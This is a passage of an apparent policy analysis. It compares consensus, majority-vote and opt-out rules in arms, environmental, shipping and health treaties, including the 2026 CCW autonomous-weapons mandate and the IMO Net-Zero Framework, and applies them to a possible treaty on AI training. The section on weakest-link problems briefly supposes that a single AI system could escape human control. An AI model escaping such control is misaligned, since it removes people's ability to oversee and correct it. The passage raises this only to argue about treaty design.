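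CCW parties held expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The parties expanded the group's task slowly. In 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", on the condition that this should not prejudge what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The campaign group Reaching Critical Will argued in its 2023 *CCW Report* that after ten years of discussion, only a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty would count as progress.

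The group produced a draft under a Dutch chair. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It also specifies that no part has reached consensus until the whole text has. A state could therefore accept this definition for three years and then reopen it over an objection to another paragraph.

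In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than seventy countries took that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Løvold of the Lex International Fund, which campaigns for a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

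Two proposals for the next step followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee on AI weapons, proposed a draft mandate that allowed an extra year, with 15 days of talks in both 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the issue.

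### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia began its procedural objections the week before the review conference, when two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted to confine observer organisations to one slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any state complained that a speaker was being political. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that Russia's target was the EU, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to the condition, although it shared Russia's opposition to a binding treaty.

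Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, so delegates talked informally instead, Stanciuc reports. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the text became weaker with almost every draft. The table follows Løvold's account of the closed meetings.

| Time | What the draft said | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
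| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Mainly the United States and Russia |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law | A compromise draft |
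| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then one without that presumption | Treaty supporters made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A further concession by supporters |
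| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Russia, which reportedly rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Løvold does not identify who asked for each alternative on Thursday. Some of the later wording also resembles what European governments wanted. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that France had called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Russia's objections were the most visible, but those governments benefited because they did not have to block the text themselves.

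The conference president announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. Under the two-year mandate, the expert group must develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and report back in 2028. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and whether it will prohibit anything, and a single state can block agreement on either question.

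The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution telling a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. Unlike the new mandate, though, that one named a convention as the result, so losing the word "protocol" was probably the bigger defeat. The new mandate is still a small advance on the experts' earlier ones, because they now have to produce a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

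### How the governments explain their positions

The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. It has argued for years that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI that governments can endorse without taking on legal duties. Critics say countries leading in these weapons want to be free to develop them. Both explanations could be true, since a government may sincerely think the law is adequate partly because the law does not restrict that government's programmes.

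Russia also maintains that existing law is enough. In Geneva its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, the delegation could not have accepted any text that contained "negotiate". The statement may also have been a bargaining tactic, like the advance commitments that Miettinen and Vanberg model.

The treaty's supporters had to decide whether a weak mandate was better than none. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours for the same reason. Some civil society groups thought accepting the weak mandate was a mistake, because it would keep the subject in the same forum until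 2028 and give governments a reason not to start talks elsewhere.

The campaigners have the stronger case if the aim is a binding text soon. If all 98 states in Stop Killer Robots' count were CCW parties and voted for a negotiating mandate, they would exceed both two-thirds (86) and three-quarters (96) of the 128 parties. But a vote would not have changed what the United States, Russia or Israel deploys. Two more years in a forum that includes those three had some value for governments that mainly wanted to restrain them, though probably not much given the mandate's wording.

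### What happened when majorities went elsewhere

States have left or bypassed consensus forums several times to make weapons treaties. The table shows which major powers stayed out of these treaties and which parties' withdrawals had taken effect by early 2026.

| Treaty | How states avoided the veto | Major military powers outside | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Canada launched separate talks | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland |
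| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway launched separate talks | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Lithuania |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | The General Assembly voted on the text | United States, Russia, India | None, but the United States renounced its signature |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | States negotiated under General Assembly rules | All nine nuclear-armed states | None |

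None of these treaties required particular states to ratify before it entered into force, so none could get stuck as the test ban did.

The landmine treaty grew out of disappointment with the CCW, whose parties agreed only on limited restrictions in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines within about a year. The rules for the final talks in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before some provisions applied. The other governments refused, and the United States left. Under a consensus rule, it could have insisted on those changes or blocked the treaty.

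About 160 states belong to the landmine treaty, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. There is also reasonable evidence that the treaty influenced some states outside it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped, and the United States, which never joined, hardly used them after 1991. In 2014 it decided to give them up everywhere except Korea, but a later administration reversed this policy, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. The treaty seems to have made the weapon less respectable in peacetime, but it did not stop Russia, which also never joined, from using it on a large scale in its war against Ukraine.

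A similar sequence led to the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2006 CCW parties failed to agree on a mandate to ban them. According to a United Nations record, Austria's delegate noted at the same conference that the parties had also failed, after five years of intensive work, to produce a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines. Norway then started talks outside the CCW that produced a treaty in Dublin in 2008.

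The United States and other non-parties returned to the CCW in 2011 with a weaker protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, many of them parties to the new treaty, refused to accept it because they feared it would make newer weapons look legitimate. This time, supporters of strict rules used the consensus rule to block a deal. Their refusal protected the stronger norm but left the largest users without even the modest limit they had offered to accept.

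The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting sales approved. That suggests the treaty had some effect on a non-party, although public criticism of Saudi Arabia's use of the weapons in Yemen also contributed. Russia had used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the start of the full-scale invasion, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine from its old stocks. Yusupov reports new threats of procurement and proliferation in 2026.

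Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty got around a veto in a different way. The treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export would be used in serious violations of the laws of war or human rights. States negotiated it by consensus under rules set by the General Assembly, because the United States had made that its condition for taking part. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three, with 23 states abstaining, including Russia, China and India.

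States negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus until the last day, so it already contained what the United States needed to vote for it. This made a walkout like the one from the landmine talks unnecessary. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it in 2013, but did not ratify it and announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. China, which had abstained from the vote, joined in 2020. It is hard to show that the treaty changed many exports, since Britain and France, both parties, sold weapons to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

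In 2017, supporters of a nuclear ban adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. They wanted to stigmatise the weapons and expected the nuclear-armed states to boycott the talks. All nine did, along with nearly all their allies. In 2020 the United States urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, which suggests it expected the treaty to have at least some political effect. Some banks and pension funds have cited the treaty when refusing to invest in nuclear weapons companies, but no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of it.

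Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the landmine and cluster munition treaties under much greater strain. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means to defend themselves. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

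The states that left the landmine treaty needed only six months to do so, but if a state is at war, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several other parties objected that the text does not allow this.

The exception held back, at least on paper, the party with the most pressing reason to use mines. It did not address the original imbalance, which was that the five states that left had given up a weapon Russia had kept. Members of an AI treaty might come under similar pressure from a rival outside it, and six months' notice would then offer little stability.

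A treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the CCW would probably begin without the United States, Russia or Israel. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, nevertheless urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition talks. The General Assembly offers another route. The 163 votes for October's resolution suggest that a majority could be found there, although supporting a resolution is much easier than accepting limits on one's own army.

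## Do majority votes and opt-outs get round a veto?

Governments had to negotiate the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside a consensus forum, and the largest military powers did not join the treaties. Some other bodies let a majority overrule a dissenting member without anyone leaving, but they differ in what the outvoted government can still refuse.

| Decision | Votes needed if consensus fails | What an outvoted government can do |
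|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | Comply or leave |
| Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds | Decline to ratify |
| Amendment to the rules on pollution from ships | Two-thirds | Object, which exempts it; enough objections stop the amendment for everyone |
| Amendment to the International Health Regulations | A simple majority | Reject the amendment by a deadline |
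| Whaling limit | Three-quarters | Object by a deadline |

### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties use an adjustment to speed up cuts in a chemical already on the protocol's list, but they need an amendment to add a new one.

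Under Article 2, the parties must first seek consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a double majority. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, the adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. It would fail with 125 votes if only 15 of them came from developed countries. Parties don't have to ratify an adopted adjustment and can't opt out of it. It binds them all, normally six months after the UN notifies them.

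An amendment to the Montreal Protocol binds only the parties that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in 2019, but did not bind the United States until after the Senate approved it in 2022.

Governments had several reasons to accept a procedure that could bind them against their will. It covers only chemicals they have already agreed to control, and the double majority protects both rich and poor countries. The original rule required the majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest users, the United States and the European Community. Developing countries won the double majority in 1990, along with a fund to help them switch to substitutes. They already had ten extra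 years to meet most limits. A party can also leave on a year's notice after its first four years, although the protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders make leaving costly.

The parties used adjustments to tighten the protocol quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and by 1992 they had agreed that developed countries would stop producing CFCs almost entirely by 1996. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

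The parties adopted every adjustment by consensus, so it is hard to say how much the voting rule contributed. A government that knows it can lose a vote has more reason to bargain for extra time or money than to refuse, so the rule may have worked without anyone using it. But the problem was also unusually manageable, because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and they developed substitutes faster than many people had expected.

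Agreement on HFCs took much longer. Governments first proposed adding them in 2009, but India, China and several Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years. Supporters could have tried to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but they waited until everyone agreed. They had little to gain from a vote, since the amendment would not have bound the large producers that opposed it.

Binding adjustments can also meet resistance in national courts. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American judges could not enforce a later decision by the protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but the judges were uneasy about an international body making US law without Congress. An AI treaty that let a council change its limits by vote would probably face the same objection.

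### How silence becomes consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, avoids slow ratifications in a different way. Its older treaties usually required two-thirds of the parties to formally accept an amendment. IMO's *Conventions* records that none of the amendments to its 1960 safety treaty adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect.

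Since the early 1970s, the IMO has written tacit acceptance into many of its treaties. An amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline. For the rules on air pollution, which are in Annex VI of a treaty called MARPOL, the procedure has five steps:

1. The IMO's environment committee approves a draft, by a simple majority if necessary.
2. The IMO circulates the draft for at least six months.
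3. The committee adopts it if two-thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting are in favour.
4. The parties have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them do, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise, the amendment takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

Tacit acceptance therefore combines a majority vote with an opt-out. It also leaves countries with large shipping registries a collective veto. Shipowners often register vessels in countries where they do little business, and Liberia and Panama alone register roughly 30% of the world's tonnage. Together with a few other countries with large registries, they could block an amendment that most governments supported.

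The opt-out has limited use. An objecting country exempts ships that fly its own flag, but MARPOL requires the other parties not to treat outsiders' ships more favourably than their own. A ship from an objecting country could therefore still be subject to the rule at foreign ports.

The IMO has used a vote to overrule major economies before. In 2011 it adopted the first mandatory energy-efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to five. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia voted against them, but the standards took effect in 2013.

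### The vote on shipping's Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would create the first global price on an industry's greenhouse gas emissions. Ships would have to meet two increasingly strict limits on the emissions from each unit of energy in their fuel. A ship that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which limit it exceeded. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries move to cleaner shipping. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) puts the expected income at up to $15 billion a year.

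In April 2025 Saudi Arabia, which opposed the framework, called for a vote on whether to approve it. The committee approved it by 63 votes to 16, and only a simple majority was needed, according to a University College London report (UCL, 2025). China, India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members voted in favour. Several Pacific island countries abstained because they thought the plan too weak. The committee planned to adopt the framework in October, and it would enter into force in March 2027, according to Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from MEPC 83*.

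The supporters had won almost 80% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds they would need for adoption. The United States used the next six months to break up that majority. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet published a statement against what they called a "Global Carbon Tax" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, 2025). In October, the administration threatened tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions against countries that supported the framework. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) adds that the administration was considering barring their ships from American ports.

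The committee met in London on 14 October 2025. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia tried to stop it from adopting its agenda but failed, Climate Home News (2025) reports. Russia was able to block the agenda alone at the autonomous weapons conference because that conference worked by consensus.

The United States then proposed that the framework take effect only through "explicit acceptance", which would require two-thirds of the parties, with more than half of the world's fleet, to confirm their acceptance in writing. Just over twenty governments supported this. Brazil's negotiator said explicit acceptance "simply does not work". The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, ruled that a clear majority wanted to keep tacit acceptance, but after another half-hour of complaints he sent the proposal to a working group. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*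 reports that China, which still supported the framework, appeared to favour the slower procedure.

On the last day, Brazil proposed a vote on the framework. Singapore raised the possibility of postponing the decision, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on postponement. After hours of argument, the members held that vote first and delayed the decision for a year by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent, according to Climate Home News (2025). China, India, Kenya, Colombia, Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas had supported the framework in April but voted for delay. Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

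Postponement needed only a simple majority, but the result suggests that the framework itself was in serious trouble. If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, and only 49 countries had opposed the delay. Some governments that wanted more time might still have voted for the framework, but it would have needed at least 22 of them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) judged that a vote on adoption could well have failed. Supporters also had to worry that countries with half of the world's tonnage might object afterwards.

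American pressure probably changed some votes. A delegate from a group of island states told the BBC that these countries relied heavily on trade with the United States and that the administration had pressed them to change position (BBC's *Landmark deal to cut global shipping emissions in tatters after US pressure*). Threats are a less convincing explanation for the positions of China and India, which are much harder to coerce. Governments also had ordinary reasons to hesitate, including the cost of cleaner fuel and doubts about the fund. Saudi Arabia's delegate argued that the IMO could not adopt the framework as "a divided house".

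The vote also delayed measures unrelated to carbon pricing. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025) notes that members had planned to adopt an emission control area in the North Atlantic at the same meeting. IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* (2026) shows that they adopted it in spring 2026, so the framework's opponents delayed it by only about six months.

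### The second deferral

The United States continued its campaign in February 2026, when American officials drafted a diplomatic cable urging dozens of governments to abandon the framework before discussing anything else (Schonhardt, 2026, *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*). Liberia, Panama and Argentina proposed an alternative without a direct fee on emissions.

Nearly 100 delegations spoke on the subject at the committee's spring meeting. They set up a working group and provisionally reserved 4 December for a vote (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). But the working group ended without an agreed text, and some delegations now argued that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI.

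The vote did not take place. On 30 November, the first day of its winter meeting, the committee extended its ordinary talks into the day set aside for the vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, asked delegates for a measure "agreed by all", a higher standard than the two-thirds majority the treaty requires.

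When the meeting closed on 4 December, Dominguez said that members wanted a compromise that could bring countries together, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, regulations and certification (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, because shipping rules depend on governments to certify vessels and inspect them in port, and a resentful minority with large fleets could make that difficult.

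Members have already weakened the proposal in their search for unity. They agreed to negotiate from a new outline, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces the two limits with a single one that would split later, but it doesn't specify when that would happen or how strict the limits would be. Companies could also invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, and possibly earn a return. The rules would start in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

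The original framework is technically still under consideration, but its adoption looks increasingly remote, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). Dominguez said the next talks, in April 2027, would focus on the new text. Carbon Brief warns that even the weaker version may not win enough support. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country would consider taking the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

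The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reported that most countries still supported the framework's basic design in December, but warned that governments might make it less ambitious to try to reach consensus. Nobody counted the supporters, so it is unknown whether they had two-thirds of the votes.

The case shows that voting can remove a legal veto while leaving a powerful state with other ways to block a decision. The United States could not stop the framework just by objecting. It needed dozens of other governments to vote for delay, and it put a lot of diplomatic effort into winning their votes. Few countries could do the same, so voting is an improvement on consensus. But the United States is one of the two countries that an AI agreement most needs to restrain. In 2026 the framework's opponents did not have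 to win a vote, because the IMO's leadership and many members preferred to keep looking for agreement.

The United States could have opted out, but that would have exempted only ships flying the American flag, which are a small share of the world's fleet. Foreign ships carry most American seaborne trade, and they would still have faced the charge. An opt-out satisfies a government only if it removes the costs the government fears.

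### Opting out of health rules and whaling limits

The International Health Regulations require 196 parties to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's constitution allows its assembly to adopt such regulations by a simple majority. They then bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. A reservation excludes or changes a particular obligation, and the assembly can object to one that would defeat the regulations' purpose.

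In June 2024 the assembly adopted amendments by consensus. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and committed governments to improving access to medical products and finance. The parties had until July 2025 to reject them. The United States did so, objecting that they would expand the WHO's authority. Italy and Israel were among the others that rejected them. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most of the remaining parties.

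Under a consensus rule for entry into force, a single rejection could have stopped the amendments for everyone. The opt-out instead let most countries go ahead. The United States still left the WHO in January 2026, but the Trump administration had announced that decision before it rejected the amendments. The amendments were also fairly modest, since they gave the WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

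The 1946 whaling convention lets governments opt out of a stronger rule, under which a three-quarters majority of the International Whaling Commission can set catch limits. These take effect after 90 days. If a government objects within that time, the others get a further period to object. The limit then binds only the governments that did not object.

In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It now catches several hundred minke whales in a typical year.

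Japan's later behaviour shows what a member without an opt-out might do. It continued to catch whales under an exception for scientific research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to reopen commercial whaling. Japan left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Norway remained a member, and its opt-out allowed it to hunt legally.

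The ban has still protected whales because, as with emissions, each country's restraint helps whatever Norway does.

### Do opt-outs buy participation with weaker rules?

Political scientists call an agreement deep if it requires governments to do much more than they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance with a treaty may show only that it requires little. Because a deep agreement requires more, fewer governments may join and more may be tempted to cheat. Drafters can attract reluctant governments by weakening the rules for everyone or by letting some governments opt out. Critics of opt-outs object that a rule isn't really deep if the most important states can refuse it.

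Suppose forty countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Ten would accept a cut of 50%, while the other thirty would accept no more than 10%. A strict treaty would attract ten members and cut emissions by 500 units. A weak treaty would attract all forty but cut emissions by only 400. If the treaty required a 10% cut and let members opt out of a further 40%, all forty could join, and emissions would fall by 800 if only the thirty opted out.

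Gilligan made a similar point in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). He argued that the trade-off depends on assuming that every member must follow the same policy, and that it can disappear if members accept different commitments. But the example assumes that the ten ambitious countries would make their full cut while the others did less. If the ten feared losing business to the other thirty, they might opt out too, and the treaty would achieve only the 400 units of the weak version.

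Trade agreements offer some of the best evidence that flexibility can support deeper cooperation. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Kucik and Reinhardt compared countries with and without effective anti-dumping laws, which let a government put extra duties on imports it considers unfairly cheap. Countries with this flexibility were more likely to join the WTO, and they accepted lower tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) examined 587 trade agreements and found that deeper ones tended to contain more flexibility.

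Evidence from environmental treaties is more mixed. Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 of them in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They found that demanding obligations deter countries from joining less than much of the theory predicts, and their results suggest that drafters can offset some of this effect with other features, such as help for poorer parties.

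These results support limited escape routes more strongly than permanent exemptions. An anti-dumping duty applies to particular products, and the government has to justify it under WTO rules, while Norway's whaling objection has no such limits. Cause and effect are also unclear in these studies, since governments that intend to comply may be the ones that insist on an escape route before they accept a demanding rule. A country that raises a tariff does fairly little harm to its partners, but one that opts out of a security agreement may leave them worse off than if they had never signed.

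### Which AI rules could bear an opt-out?

In the imaginary forty-state treaty on AI training, the council could safely allow opt-outs where one government's refusal leaves the other parties almost as well protected. If Japan wanted to report its data centres' electricity use in a different format, for example, inspectors could convert the figures. Tacit acceptance would suit such rules well because the council could update them often without waiting for forty parliaments.

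Governments could also be allowed to opt out of many technical standards, including those for incident databases, staff training and the design of secure logs. But standards for measuring computing power need more care. A government that opted out of these could choose its own method of counting the operations in a training run. If it counted half as many, it would double its limit and so, in effect, opt out of the cap.

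The effect of an opt-out may also depend on which country uses it. If the treaty required developers to protect model weights from theft, a country with no frontier developers could refuse the rule without doing much harm, at least until a developer moved there. If the United States or China refused it, thieves could steal a dangerous model there, however well the other parties protected theirs.

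A cap on the most dangerous training runs would not work if any country able to exceed it could opt out, because a single dangerous system could be enough to cause the harm the cap is meant to prevent. Thresholds that countries set for themselves would offer little protection for the same reason. If the country that opted out gained a lead, other governments would also have good reason to opt out. The treaty could let parties choose how to enforce the cap, or give them extra time to comply for less dangerous systems, but the cap itself would have to apply to every party.

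Removing the opt-out brings back the veto problem. The IMO's thresholds would not solve it if drafters replaced shipping tonnage with computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it tracked, so if holders of half the world's capacity could block a decision by objecting, the United States could potentially do so alone. A double majority like Montreal's would have a similar effect if one of the groups contained only the United States and China, because a majority of that group would require both countries.

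## Could a smaller group of states make an AI agreement work?

A group of willing states could agree to limit AI training without asking the rest, as Canada and its partners did when they banned landmines outside the CCW. Outsiders could not veto the text, but they could still build the system that the members had promised not to build. A smaller agreement would therefore work only if it included, or could restrain, every state able to build that system.

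### When one outsider is enough

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global problems by how countries' efforts combine. Some, such as climate change, depend on total effort, so each country's restraint helps whatever the others do. Others depend on the weakest participant. Travellers could carry smallpox out of any country where it still circulated, so eradicating it meant stopping it in every country. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. For a few problems, such as deflecting an asteroid, one country's effort can be enough to protect everyone.

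AI raises problems of all these kinds. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to make AI systems safe and publishes it, every country can use it. Reducing fraud and faulty products depends more on total effort, since each country that regulates its own companies removes part of the harm.

If a single AI system could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people, a cap on the most dangerous systems depends on the weakest participant. Every state able to train such a system then has a veto in practice, whatever the treaty's voting rule, because it can defeat the treaty's purpose without taking part in its meetings.

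Limiting AI training would be harder than eradicating smallpox in one respect. Somalia wanted to get rid of the disease but lacked the means, so other countries could help with money and staff. A state that broke a limit on AI training would be able to comply but choose not to.

Not everyone accepts that one system could do so much harm. If the danger grows with the number of unsafe systems, or if countries with good AI defences could contain an unsafe one, even a partial agreement would reduce the risk. The argument for including every capable state therefore depends on how plausible it is that a single system could cause a catastrophe.

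### Which states could exceed a limit?

At present, an agreement among very few states could work. About 15% of the AI supercomputer capacity that the research group Epoch AI tracked in 2025 was in China, and most of the rest was in the United States. These shares are rough, because Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. In January 2026 it reported that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. American companies still have the strongest public models in late 2026, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

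An agreement therefore needs at least the United States and China. If the United States and its allies stopped at a certain level of capability without China, past trends suggest that Chinese developers would reach that level about seven months later, and they could then go beyond it. They might take longer without a leader to follow, because followers learn from leaders' published research and can train their own models on leaders' outputs. Even so, few American governments would stop while China remained free to continue.

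The number of capable states will also grow if nobody controls the inputs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in four years, even if chips became no cheaper. Dozens of governments could then afford such a run, compared with only two or three now.

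Countries that supply AI hardware can slow other countries' progress in AI without leading in it themselves. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Including Taiwan would be awkward because most governments do not recognise it as a state and UN treaties are generally closed to it. It belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement could use similar wording if China accepted it.

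Countries that host large data centres matter too. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building them with American chips, and a developer might rent capacity there to avoid a limit at home.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Economists have a simple model of why states stay out of agreements that would benefit them. Barrett set out a version of it in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). It describes a total-effort problem, in which each state can act or not. Acting costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. Because b is smaller than c, no state acts alone.

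If k states form a coalition and all of them act, each member gets kb − c and each outsider gets kb. The coalition is worth having only if kb is at least c. The stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition, for two reasons:

- If a member leaves the smallest worthwhile coalition, the others no longer gain from acting, so they stop. The state that left gets nothing, and it would have done at least as well by staying.
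- If a member leaves a larger coalition, the others carry on. The state that left loses b but saves c, so it comes out ahead. Members keep leaving until the coalition is down to the smallest worthwhile size.

Suppose there are forty states, b is 1 and c is 2.5. The smallest whole number k for which kb is at least c is three.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Would a member gain by leaving? |
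|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | Yes, so the two never act |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | No, because the other two would stop and it would get 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | Yes, it would get 3 |
| 40 | 37.5 | None are left | Yes, it would get 39 |

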